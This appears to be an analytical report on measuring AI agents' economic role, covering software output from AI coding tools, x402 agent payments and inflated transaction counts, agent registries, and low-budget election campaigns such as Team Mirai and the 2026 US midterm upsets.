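Software also provides the best evidence of how much extra activity becomes output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with usage data from GitHub's owner, Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many non-adopters from the adoption week were probably using AI privately.

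The tools came in three generations, which roughly match the lower levels of the ladder. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40 percent. Agents that write and edit alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180 percent. The table gives the combined effect of all three at each stage of making software.

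| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the fact that people still review code and launch products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. With that elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights, output at one stage is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and code beyond that adds almost nothing.

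The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown on three of four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and barely changed on the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

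A share of activity measured in lines of code or commits would therefore greatly overstate what agents contribute to the economy. The review bottleneck is a particular problem for small groups, because ten people can review only so much code. However, the study does not cover software that companies make for internal use, and it appeared in May 2026, before the models that raised the RLI score from 15.8 to 41.3 percent. If newer agents can review code as well as write it, the gap between commits and releases should narrow, and analysts could look for this in the same records.

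### Early readings and false ones

The RLI is probably the earliest of these measures to change, because agents must be able to do a project before firms can hand it to them. Usage records follow, then releases and sales, and finally value added. A capability can take a long time to affect output, as it has in coding.

The RLI is also the hardest to fake, because Scale Labs keeps the 230 projects it uses for scoring private (out of 240) and people judge the results. But AI companies advertise their scores, so they have reason to tune models to this kind of project. A model can then improve more on the RLI than on other work.

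Companies can easily exaggerate how much work their agents do, as the shopping app Nate allegedly did. They can also understate it by hiding agents from clients who expect to pay for human work. To check, auditors would have to inspect a sample of finished jobs and establish whether a person or an agent did each step, which they have no reason to do in an ordinary financial audit.

### Who controls the agents

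Even a perfect measure of agents' share of the economy would not show who benefits. Suppose agents run $20 billion of a $1 trillion economy, and small groups control $5 billion of that. Some years later, agents run $200 billion of an economy the same size, and small groups control $10 billion. Agents' share has grown from 2 to 20 percent and small groups' agent-run output has doubled, but small groups' portion of all agent-run output has fallen from 25 to 5 percent.

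The best-documented cases at the upper levels come from large companies. Anthropic's 26 percent figure is for a company with thousands of employees. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that one Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with drivers, file storage and a login screen. Because an agent did the coordinating, one person could direct far more agents than the models of managers' limited attention would suggest. However, the system was a prototype, and Anthropic chose the example to advertise its model.

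The engineer also had access to Anthropic's computers. If 1,000 agents each wrote an average of ten tokens (word fragments) a second for eight days, they would produce about 6.9 billion tokens. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million, that would cost about $276,000, not counting the text the agents had to read. A well-funded startup could afford this once, but most small groups could not.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Even those companies would be larger than a small group, and a national figure for the share of economic activity run by agents would not show whether the work belonged to companies of 100 people or of 100,000.

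Telling these outcomes apart requires data on agent-run output, broken down by the size of the controlling group. Each record would need the value added by supervised work and by agent-run businesses, and the number of people in that group. The data would also have to combine companies with the same owner, or one person with 200 agent-run companies would appear as 200 small groups.

Nobody appears to publish data on the share of economic activity run by AI agents. The US Census Bureau and McKinsey ask firms whether they use AI, which doesn't measure how much output agents produce. AI companies know how much work their agents do for each customer, but often not how many people the customer pays or what the work is worth. Tax offices have revenue and payroll records but no information about agents. A statistical office could link the AI companies' records to the tax records under confidentiality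 rules, as it already does with other business records. A cheaper start would be to add two questions to an existing business survey: what share of revenue comes from work that no person approves step by step, and how many people, including contractors, the business pays.

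## Accounts and payments held by AI agents

Anyone can look up part of what AI agents spend, although statistical offices do not measure what agents produce. Some agents buy data and computing with digital tokens that move on a blockchain, a shared public ledger where new entries appear within seconds. If small groups were running large businesses with agents, some of their purchases might appear there long before a business survey picked them up. But the ledger lists only accounts and amounts, so it does not show who or what controls an account.

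### What it means for an agent to hold money

An agent could hold money by legally owning it, by controlling the cryptographic key that moves it, or by having someone's permission to spend it.

AI agents cannot legally own money today. The law treats software as property, so the money an agent handles belongs to the person or company behind it. LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, points out that an agent cannot open a bank account or pass a credit check. A company can let an agent run its bank account, but the company still owns the balance.

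An AI agent can control a blockchain account if it has the account's secret key. The blockchain accepts any transfer with a valid signature from that key, whether a person or a program produced it, so the agent can spend the balance without human approval. The agent's control is rarely exclusive, because the person who runs it can usually copy the key or switch the agent off. Often a wallet company keeps the keys and tops up its customers' agents from a single treasury.

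An account owner can also let an agent spend from the account within limits, much like giving an employee a company card. The account stays in the owner's name.

Published counts of AI agents' accounts nearly always cover accounts whose keys an agent controls. This is because no agent legally owns an account, and most of the spending that people delegate to agents goes through banks and card networks, which do not publish it.

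### An x402 payment, step by step

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web request. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required," which engineers reserved in the 1990s. According to Visa, fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic, so websites relied on advertising.

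Suppose an agent that compares prices needs a page from Firecrawl, a web-scraping service that charges one cent per query.

1. The agent's software requests the page.
2. Firecrawl's server returns code 402 with the price, the accepted token and the account to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization to move one cent to that account, then repeats the request with the authorization attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that settles such payments, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. The facilitator also pays the network's fee, known as gas.
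5. The server delivers the page.

Anyone can then see the payer's account, the seller's account, the facilitator's account and the amount. The ledger does not record the web request, so a reader cannot tell whether the seller delivered anything. A reader also cannot tell whether the payer was an agent, a simple script or a person. The investor Noah Levine paid $0.47 through x402 for the data for an article about agent payments, and his purchase would look the same on the ledger as an agent's.

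### Cards and mandates

Visa distinguishes purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from tiny payments between programs. x402 mainly serves the second kind. Several other schemes adapt cards or add a layer of permission:

- OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets a shopper complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant.
- Google's AP2 uses mandates, which are signed instructions that set a price ceiling, a time window and the actions allowed. An agent can then buy something while its user is away.
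- Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps a tamper-resistant record that links what the user authorized to what the agent did.
- Visa's scheme combines spending limits with a substitute for the card number.
- MPP, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, can put many payments into one session. The blockchain records the opening and the settlement, however many payments occur in between.

Some tools still require a person to approve every payment. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* gives the example of Base MCP, which lets agents propose payments on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, but requires the user to confirm each one. The article estimates that confirming each of the 2.89 million x402 payments in May 2026 by hand would have taken 4,000 to 12,000 hours.

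These schemes make public counts harder to interpret. If a business moves its agents from x402 to MPP sessions, a thousand payments can appear as two ledger entries, and if it gives them cards, the payments disappear from the ledger. The published total would fall even if agents bought more.

### From $24 million to $1.6 million

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI agents had made $24 million in payments over 30 days, citing x402's own website. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, checked the figure against blockchain records compiled by Allium, a data company, and found about $3 million for the same period. Artemis Analytics, another data company, had built a filter to remove wash trading between accounts under the same control. This reduced the total to $1.6 million, a fifteenth of the reported figure.

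The website's figure may have been old. In July, LCX found the same $24 million on the homepage as four months earlier, so the page was probably not being updated. The homepage also listed 75 million transactions in 30 days. Base's busiest month was November 2025, with 64 million, and it averaged about 4.4 million every 30 days in the first half of 2026. Other blockchains could have made up some of the difference.

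Outsiders cannot check the wash-trading filter's results because Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret. The secrecy is sensible, since operators could otherwise design traffic to avoid the filter. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that Artemis judged an average of 64 percent of x402 transactions artificial between November 9, 2025 and February 7, 2026, and 90 percent on the worst day.

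One episode suggests that the filter can let artificial payments through. In the last two weeks of January, about 62 percent of the transactions that Artemis considered real took place on Polygon, a blockchain whose share had been much smaller. Four Pillars examined Polygon's records and found that 30 new wallets had made 1.93 million of the 2.10 million payments. Each wallet sent one cent to the same account about 3,800 times a day, and nearly all of these payments stopped on February 1. They totaled only $19,300. The account belonged to a platform that sells data for agents, so Four Pillars does not rule out a genuine test of that service.

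### How TRM separates agents from scripts

Even a payment between strangers need not involve an agent. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) tries to estimate how much x402 spending involves agents. Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, starts with all payments that known facilitators settled on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. These totaled $52.7 million across 198.9 million transactions, or about 26 cents each.

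Three screens then remove payments that do not look like commerce. The first removes accounts that pay themselves, the second removes bulk flows from one or two payers, and the third removes sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. About $25.6 million remains.

Hodge applies two tests to the remainder. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator broadcast its payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted for months and that the payer had either joined a public registry of agents or paid more than one seller. Of the screened money, 7.5 percent passes the permissive test and 0.6 percent passes the strict test. The table converts these shares to dollars and averages them over the roughly 16 months to September 2026.

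| Stage | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Everything settled | $52.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Likely commerce | $25.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Agents, permissive test | $1.9 million | $120,000 |
| Agents, strict test | $154,000 | $9,600 |

Hodge also estimates that agents moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which matches the strict test. The number of active agents rose in the spring, peaked mid-year and then fell.

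The assumption that an agent's payments vary in price is the one most likely to cause an undercount. An agent that buys the same one-cent weather report every hour would count as a script, and Hodge acknowledges that many of today's agents may do only one job. The limit on payment size could matter as much. Payments above $1 make up 95 percent of x402's value, according to Chainalysis data reported by TFTC, a Bitcoin news site. A test that excludes payers who average more than a dollar therefore misses many of the accounts that move the most money.

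The tests can also overcount. An operator with ten wallets can satisfy the ten-buyer screen, and a few lines of code can make a script vary its prices. The two percentages come from two different definitions, and the true share could be higher or lower than both.

x402 probably captures very little of what agents spend. The eight-day run in which 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system would have cost about $276,000 at list prices, nearly twice the strict total for all x402 payments in 16 months. Companies generally pay for that kind of computing through ordinary invoices.

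### Why the totals disagree

Visa and Artemis reported $15.0 million in adjusted volume across 109.6 million transactions from x402's launch to April 21, 2026. Coinbase reported $50 million across 165 million transactions that same month, so the adjusted volume was about 70 percent lower. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later total, from August. About 4,000 wallets accounted for 90 percent of that $19 million, or roughly $4,300 each over more than a year, which is far less than a large organization spends.

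The $25.6 million left after TRM's screens is higher partly because it covers more months. Artemis also looks for money that cycles between accounts, while Hodge's screens are based on concentration and the number of buyers. A seller with nine genuine customers fails Hodge's screens but might pass Artemis's.

Analysts also disagree about which transfers belong to x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts payments on Base from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 under three rules. Counting every transfer of USDC (the stablecoin that nearly all x402 payments use) sent by accounts that ever relayed an x402 payment gives $42.3 billion. Counting only transfers with the type of signed authorization that x402 uses gives $772 million. Counting only those that also came through a listed facilitator gives $44.1 million. Adding the paper's less precise total for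 Solana brings this last figure to $53.2 million, slightly more than TRM found on three blockchains over a longer period.

Coverage can change quickly too. Solana Compass' *Solana flips Base in daily x402 transactions for the first time* puts Solana's share of monthly volume at about 70 percent in mid-August, so a total for Base alone could now miss most of the market. Dune, a data platform, identifies x402 payments by facilitator and labels them all as business-to-business commerce with high confidence, so an account that pays itself would count as commerce.

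Even figures from a single company can conflict. CryptoRank reports that in December 2025 Artemis counted more than $335 million in raw volume and judged 81 percent of it artificial. That would leave about $64 million, but the adjusted total four months later was $15.0 million. A cumulative total cannot fall unless the counting rules change. CryptoSlate, also citing Artemis, reports that adjusted transactions peaked at 4.85 million a month. Twelve months at that peak would be 58 million transactions, about half of the 109.6 million in Visa's report. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals work out to about 14 cents.

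A series that is always calculated the same way can show a trend even when its absolute values are unreliable. In the monthly figures that CryptoSlate cites, adjusted volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. The number of transactions also fell but recovered to 2.89 million by May.

Most of these analysts have a commercial interest in agent payments. Levine is an investment partner at a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, and Visa paid for its study and sells payment services for agents. TRM sells monitoring tools, and Hodge ends the article by arguing that this market will need compliance. Levine and Visa still published figures far below the headline ones, which makes their figures more believable than claims that make the industry look good. Ling and colleagues are academics and do not appear to sell anything in this market.

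The sums are small by any of these counts. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites a report by Keyrock, a crypto trading firm, of $73 million in agent payments over a year. Visa processes about $14.5 trillion a year, roughly 200,000 times as much.

### Why faking is cheap

Wash trading costs little because the money comes back. Someone with two wallets can send a cent back and forth between them all day, paying only the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 136.7 million payments they counted on Base cost about $356,000, or about a quarter of a cent each. Facilitators paid for the gas, so the payers paid almost nothing for much of the period.

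A million fake payments would cost about $2,600, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Dollar volume is even cheaper to fake, because the gas fee does not rise with the amount transferred. A thousand transfers of $1,000 between one person's wallets create $1 million in volume for about $2.60.

Operators have a reason to inflate their transaction counts. x402scan, a website that tracks the x402 protocol, ranks services by completed transactions, and promoters of some digital tokens cite transaction counts as evidence of demand. A high count is not a trustworthy sign of demand, because an operator without customers can produce one about as cheaply as an operator with customers.

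Ling and colleagues sorted every payment by what they could prove from the ledger. They called a payment fictitious if an account paid itself, or if the payment took place within a group of wallets whose money never left the group. They called it internal if the payer's and seller's wallets were linked, for example because one source had funded both. They left all other payments unattributed.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
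|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21% | 54% |
| Internal to linked wallets | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed | 15% | 29% |

Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, which Ling and colleagues identify as the operator lnpay, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one account. That account received $415,765 and returned all but $6,917 to the wallet that had supplied the money.

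Ling and colleagues argue that internal payments should not count as independent purchases, just as entries in a payment processor's internal books do not count as sales. They make no claim about anyone's intentions. The payments need not be deceptive, because a wallet company that runs agents for many customers could produce the same pattern.

Payments that were not provably fictitious totaled $20.3 million over the nine months, but only $188,000 demonstrably went to a service listed in Coinbase's catalog from a payer outside that service's group. The monthly average is therefore between about $20,000 and $2.2 million. The upper figure includes internal payments that may not be genuine, and the lower one excludes private services that are not listed in the catalog.

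Daily payments on Base also fell by about 684,000 after Coinbase's facilitator, by far the largest, began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026. Some operators were winding down their campaigns that month, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. But a small fee would probably not have driven away so many customers who wanted the data.

### Registered agents and their owners

A count of registered agents has the same weakness as a count of payments. The main public registry follows ERC-8004, a standard in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Each entry is a token in its owner's wallet, and the agent's payment address is initially the owner's address. The owner can sell the token, so even in this system a person owns the agent.

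*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every agent registration on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to May 13, 2026, and found about 173,000 agents. Only about 12,000 of them, or 7 percent, had a valid description file and at least one working service. The share was 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base. On Ethereum, 1 percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the agents, and 446 batch transactions created nearly half of them.

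The registry also lets customers rate agents, but ratings are nearly as easy to fabricate as payments. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a second wallet. Posting a fake rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and well under a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as part of apparently coordinated groups, depending on the blockchain. On Base, removing those reviewers' ratings left 87 percent of the rated agents with no valid rating.

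These results weaken TRM's strict test, which accepts registration as evidence that a payer is an agent. An operator could register a wallet that runs a simple script.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on January 27, 2026, shows that relatively few people can control a large number of agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Only about 185,000 agents, or 12 percent, had ever posted or commented. If all 17,000 people had at least one active agent, they would average 11 active agents each.

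*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points to a similar number of owners. It found 18,651 accounts on the social network X that owned agents. Almost a third of those accounts had no followers, which suggests that some people had opened several, so the number of people may be lower. Among Moltbook's first 22,020 agents, 31 percent had names that came in batches, including 167 called "coalition_node."

Registrations continued to grow faster than activity. The homepage later showed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that only 175,036 had posted or commented by March 29. The 185,000 in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* runs to October 6, so few new agents seem to have become active in those six months, although the two studies collected their data separately. Moltbook does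 not check whether an account belongs to an agent, so people may run some of the active accounts.

### Counting by controlling group

A better signpost would be the number of groups that repeatedly pay outside sellers. Analysts would first combine all the wallets that one person or company controls. They would then count only groups that had paid at least two unrelated sellers in each of several months. They would also publish how much each group spent.

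Suppose 10,000 wallets make x402 payments. One operator controls 9,000 of them and pays itself, 600 people try the system once, and the remaining 400 wallets belong to 150 businesses that buy data every month. Counting those 150 businesses would be a better measure than the usual headline figure of 10,000 agents. To inflate the count from 150 to 300, someone would have to set up 150 apparently unrelated buyers, each with its own source of funds, and keep them spending for months.

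Half of the payments on Base came from 112 wallets, but when Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, they attributed half of the payments to just three operators.

Repeated activity alone is a poor test of real use. The wallets that made fictitious payments remained active for a median of 220 days, compared with only 16 days for the customers of advertised services. Chainalysis regards refilling a wallet as a sign of real use. In its latest data, the share of wallets that received new money within 30 days of their first funding rose from 70.6 percent for those that began in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3 percent for those that began in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. But an operator running a fleet of wallets would refill them too, so the increase may not reflect more real use.

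wallstreet:online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that the median wait between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. People are evidently creating wallets specifically for x402, but this too would happen whether the customers were real or fake.

Chainalysis counted 138 million payments on Base through September 2026, but Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by June 23. At the average pace of the first half of the year, Base would have added about 14 million by the end of September, so either traffic slowed sharply or the two studies used different counting methods.

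Other recent counts come from companies that measure their own traffic. The payments company t54 runs a facilitator on the XRP Ledger, another blockchain. Adrian, in *x402-Zahlungen*, reports that t54's dashboard showed almost 12 million x402 payments on October 3, but cautions that the figure does not establish how many users there are or how much they spend. COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı* reports a similar claim from t54's founder in an interview published on November 15. On Base, t54 also operates one of the largest groups of linked wallets that Ling and colleagues found, and fewer than 1 percent of that group's 29.5 million payments went to anyone outside it. Nobody appears to have published the same check for the XRP Ledger.

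The ledger alone cannot show who controls a wallet. An operator can hide the connection between its wallets by funding each one separately through an exchange, while a wallet company's shared treasury can make unrelated customers look like one group. *AgentValve* (2026) suggests having agents limit how much they risk on one another. If honest agents together are willing to risk at most $50 on a group, adding a thousand fake members does not raise that limit. A signpost could likewise count only the amount outsiders are willing to risk on a group.

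Wallet companies and facilitators could provide much of the missing information, since many know who their customers are. If they reported how many separate customers made repeated outside payments, and how many people each one employed, analysts could see whether groups of ten people were beginning to spend like companies of a thousand.

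## Election wins by small campaign teams

Votes are hard to fake. Someone who controls a thousand crypto wallets can look like a thousand customers but still has only one vote. Election officials check voters against a register and usually count ballots in front of observers, so inflating a result takes fraud at many polling places by people who could go to prison for it. The reasons people voted as they did are much harder to establish, and a campaign with four staff can win real votes for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

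### Votes, staff, money and volunteers

This signpost compares the votes or seats a campaign wins with its paid staff, total spending and volunteers. The count of paid staff should include consultants and agency workers, as it should for a company.

The total spent on a campaign has to include spending by outside groups. American super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with the candidate. By June 2026, super PACs linked to AI companies had put more than $37 million into congressional races, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that in some races they had spent more than the candidates they supported. A super PAC backed by a co-founder of OpenAI bought $877,000 of ads in a Montana primary that its candidate won by 30 points, and that money would not appear in the candidate's own accounts.

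Volunteers do not count toward a group's size because they are unpaid, but analysts should record their number separately. A campaign with three paid staff and 5,000 volunteers has the labor of a large organization, and candidates could recruit volunteers long before AI.

How much a small team's win means also depends on the office. A candidate for the US House of Representatives often has only a dozen or so paid staff, so a win by five people is remarkable mainly if they also had little money. Competitive House campaigns raised a median of $5 million in 2024, according to a guide for Democratic campaigns quoted in The Connector (2026), a newsletter about politics and organizing. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of campaign budgets go to paid media. Headcount is more informative for a presidential campaign or a national party, which has usually needed hundreds or thousands of staff.

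### Team Mirai's eleven seats

Japan has the best-known case of a young party that built its campaign around AI. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, founded Team Mirai ("future") in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of parliament that July. On February 8, 2026, the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the more powerful lower house, more than its goal of five. Asia Times (2026) reports that it received 3.97 million votes, or 6.9 percent. According to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, the party had 14 candidates and only about 2,600 registered members.

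*Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Team Mirai received about $1 million in public funding because of Anno's upper-house seat, and that he began hiring engineers with it. If that had been the party's whole budget, each vote in February would have cost about 25 cents. The true figure is probably higher, because parties also raise private money. The article does not report how many people the party paid, so votes per paid worker remain unknown.

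The party used three main tools. A chatbot explained the party's policies and collected nearly 39,000 questions and about 6,200 suggestions. An "AI Interviewer" asked voters about an issue, challenged their answers and compared their views with the party's platform. Voters have spent about 8,000 hours with it since 2025. Action Board, an app that turns volunteering into a game, recorded about 100,000 actions a day shortly before the election.

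Even if every question had come from a different supporter, the chatbot would have reached only 1 percent of the party's voters. Eight thousand hours is about what four full-time interviewers work in a year, a real saving for a tiny party but far less than the labor of a large one. The software organized the 100,000 daily actions, but people carried them out. The total comes to almost 40 actions per registered member, so either many non-members took part or an action could be as small as sharing a post.

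Japan's voting system explains how Team Mirai's votes became seats. Voters fill 289 lower-house seats in single-member districts and 176 from regional party lists. A 6.9 percent share of the 176 list seats is 12, about what the party won. The same votes spread evenly over single-member districts would probably have won nothing. The system also explains some of the party's support, because voters are more willing to back a small party when their votes are unlikely to be wasted, but it does not otherwise explain why almost four million people chose Team Mirai.

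Anno was also already well known. He had founded two AI companies, published a science fiction novel, and come fifth of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024, with more than 150,000 votes. By February 2026 he had been in parliament for half a year.

Analysts quoted in The Star give Team Mirai's policy platform much of the credit. Other parties promised to suspend the consumption tax on food, while Team Mirai wanted to keep the tax and help families in other ways. Sanders and Schneier write that the party "maintained" this position after considering suggestions from its app, so the chatbot probably did not produce the policy. The old left-wing opposition collapsed in the same election, leaving many voters looking for another party. Team Mirai won 11 percent of the list votes of people with no party allegiance.

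AI may have helped Team Mirai more as a campaign issue than as a campaign tool. Its candidates were engineers who promised self-driving buses and government chatbots, which some voters wanted. A party of farmers with the same software might have won far fewer votes. Comparing Team Mirai with other parties that adopt its tools would help separate the two effects, and this may soon be possible because the software is free to use. Sanders and Schneier, who favor this kind of politics, report that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use two of the tools, but those are for following bills and tracking political money, not for winning votes.

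Team Mirai's eleven seats are 2.4 percent of the lower house, but the party may have more influence than that share suggests. The ruling coalition lacks a majority in the upper house and has looked to Team Mirai for votes there, according to Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026). The party has also decided to limit how many candidates it runs in the local elections of spring 2027. Software cannot replace candidates, so a party that wants hundreds of council seats needs hundreds of suitable people.

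### Low-budget winners in the 2026 midterms

Democrats took the House from the Republicans in the US elections of November 3, 2026. The Connector counts eleven Democrats who won long-shot House races after spending less than $1 million by mid-October. The table shows three of them.

| Winner and district | Winner's money to mid-October | Opponent's money | Winning margin | Trump's margin there in 2024 |
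|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakesha Womack, North Carolina 14th | about $55,000 spent | nearly $2 million spent | 6,415 votes | 14 points |
| Victoria Broderick, Tennessee 4th | $90,062 spent | $508,166 spent | under 400 votes | 24 points |
| Leticia Gutierrez, Texas 9th | $215,000 raised | over $2.5 million raised | 15 points | 20 points |

Womack, who had never run for office, told reporters that her money went on "signs, a lot of lit, and a lot of gas," according to WFAE's *How LaKesha Womack's $56,000 campaign (and President Trump) sunk powerful Republican* (2026). Her vote share and margin imply that she received about 149,000 votes and spent about 37 cents per vote, while her opponent, Tim Moore, spent about $14. In another race, Broderick spent roughly 90 cents per vote and the incumbent, Scott DesJarlais, about $5.

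Both campaigns must have had very small paid teams. Broderick's $90,062 would have covered two salaries of $45,000 for a year, with almost nothing left for other expenses. But votes per dollar counts every vote, including those of people who would have backed any Democrat. The candidate also benefited from the party's name, county organizations and years of national publicity without paying for them.

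Nearly all the evidence points to a national swing. *Victoria Broderick's $90,000 Campaign Flips Trump-Won Tennessee District in Major Midterm Upset* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Democrats gained a net 45 seats. WFAE links the North Carolina results to President Trump's record-low approval ratings and reports that Democrats could go from four of the state's 14 seats to ten. Richard Hudson, one of the defeated Republicans, chaired the committee that works to elect Republicans to the House, so he almost certainly had enough money and advice. When so many incumbents in one state lose on the same night, a shared cause is the most likely explanation.

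The district maps increased the effect of the swing. North Carolina's Republican legislators had drawn districts to win 11 of the 14 seats. A party that spreads its voters over that many districts has a thinner margin in each, so one large swing can flip several at once. Tennessee's new map moved parts of Nashville into Broderick's once-rural district, according to WKMS's *This Tennessee Democrat ousted an eight-term congressman with less than $100K*. She won only the two most populous of its 11 counties, which Wadhwani's *Victoria Broderick claims victory over U.S. Rep. Scott DesJarlais* lists as Davidson and Rutherford. DesJarlais had beaten her by 43 points in 2024, but that was under the old boundaries.

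The geography of Womack's win also fits poorly with the idea that her campaign caused it. She said she concentrated on the rural parts of the district. WFAE's *U.S. Congressman Tim Moore, a longtime fixture of NC politics, defeated* (2026) reports that Moore still won the five westernmost counties and lost by about two to one in the 28 precincts of Mecklenburg County, which contains Charlotte. Her campaign may have reduced his lead in the rural counties. An analyst could check this by comparing the swing there with the swing in similar counties where the Democrat did not campaign.

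Local events mattered in some places. Gutierrez's majority-Hispanic district moved toward her after immigration agents killed a construction worker, Lorenzo Salgado Araujo, in July, and his son campaigned with her. She won by 15 points in a district that Trump had carried by 20, a shift too large for campaign software to plausibly explain.

Some of these candidates may have gained from being ignored. An anonymous Democratic campaign manager told The Connector that the party had not been watching 20 to 25 of the races it won. Republicans had little reason to spend heavily against opponents who seemed certain to lose, and some could not tell they were at risk because nobody paid for polls.

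The early accounts of the Womack and Broderick races do not credit AI. In an interview quoted in Childress's *Unlikely political newcomer unseats NC powerhouse despite big challenges*, Womack thanked "amazing volunteers and county party chairs" for knocking on doors. Broderick said in NewsChannel 5's *'It felt so good'* that she had worked for two and a half years without stopping. She has a job in technical support and may well have used a chatbot to write leaflets, but no report describes it. Underfunded candidates have also won without AI in the past. In 2014 Dave Brat, an economics professor who spent about $200,000, beat the House majority leader, Eric Cantor, in a Republican primary. Cantor had spent more than $5 million.

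### Separating AI from a national swing

Eleven low-budget winners might be a record, or might be ordinary for a year with a large swing. Counting such winners in every past election, using one definition, would show which. A low-budget winner could be a candidate who took a seat that forecasters considered safe for the other party, after campaign and outside spending of less than $1 million in 2026 dollars. The count is feasible because the Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects the accounts of federal campaigns. One FEC summary compares congressional fundraising and spending at the same point in each election cycle since 2013–14. Nobody appears to have published the count for earlier swing years such as 2010 and 2018.

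The count also needs to be adjusted for the national swing, because a small difference in the swing can have a large effect on the number of upsets. Suppose 40 low-budget Democrats are each expected to lose by 6 points given the national swing, and district results vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each candidate then has a 12 percent chance of winning, and four or five of them win. If the swing toward Democrats is 4 points larger, each has a 34 percent chance and about 14 win, three times as many with no change in their campaigns.

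Margins are better than wins for this purpose, since a few hundred votes decided Broderick's seat. Each candidate's excess margin can be written as

Excess = actual margin − (earlier margin in the district + swing elsewhere)

Trump carried Womack's district by 14 points, and she won it by about 2. If comparable districts moved 12 points toward the Democrats, her expected result was a 2-point loss, and she beat it by about 4 points. If they moved 16 points, as they may have in North Carolina, she did no better than expected. Trump's margin must be for the district's new boundaries, and the analysis must include low-budget candidates who lost as well as those who won.

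The last step is to compare campaigns that used AI heavily with those that did not. A direct comparison would have been badly misleading in 2026, because Republicans used more AI and the national swing went against them. The invented figures below show the change in margin since the previous election for 200 campaigns, assuming AI adds exactly one point to the margin of every campaign that uses it.

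| | Heavy AI users | Other campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40 campaigns, +13 points | 60 campaigns, +12 points |
| Republicans | 60 campaigns, −11 points | 40 campaigns, −12 points |
| Everyone | −1.4 points | +2.4 points |

When both parties are pooled, the AI users seem to do almost 4 points worse, even though AI helped all of them. Comparing campaigns within each party shows the one-point gain. Real data would need further matching on money, incumbency and redrawn boundaries, because campaigns that adopt new tools early may also have better managers.

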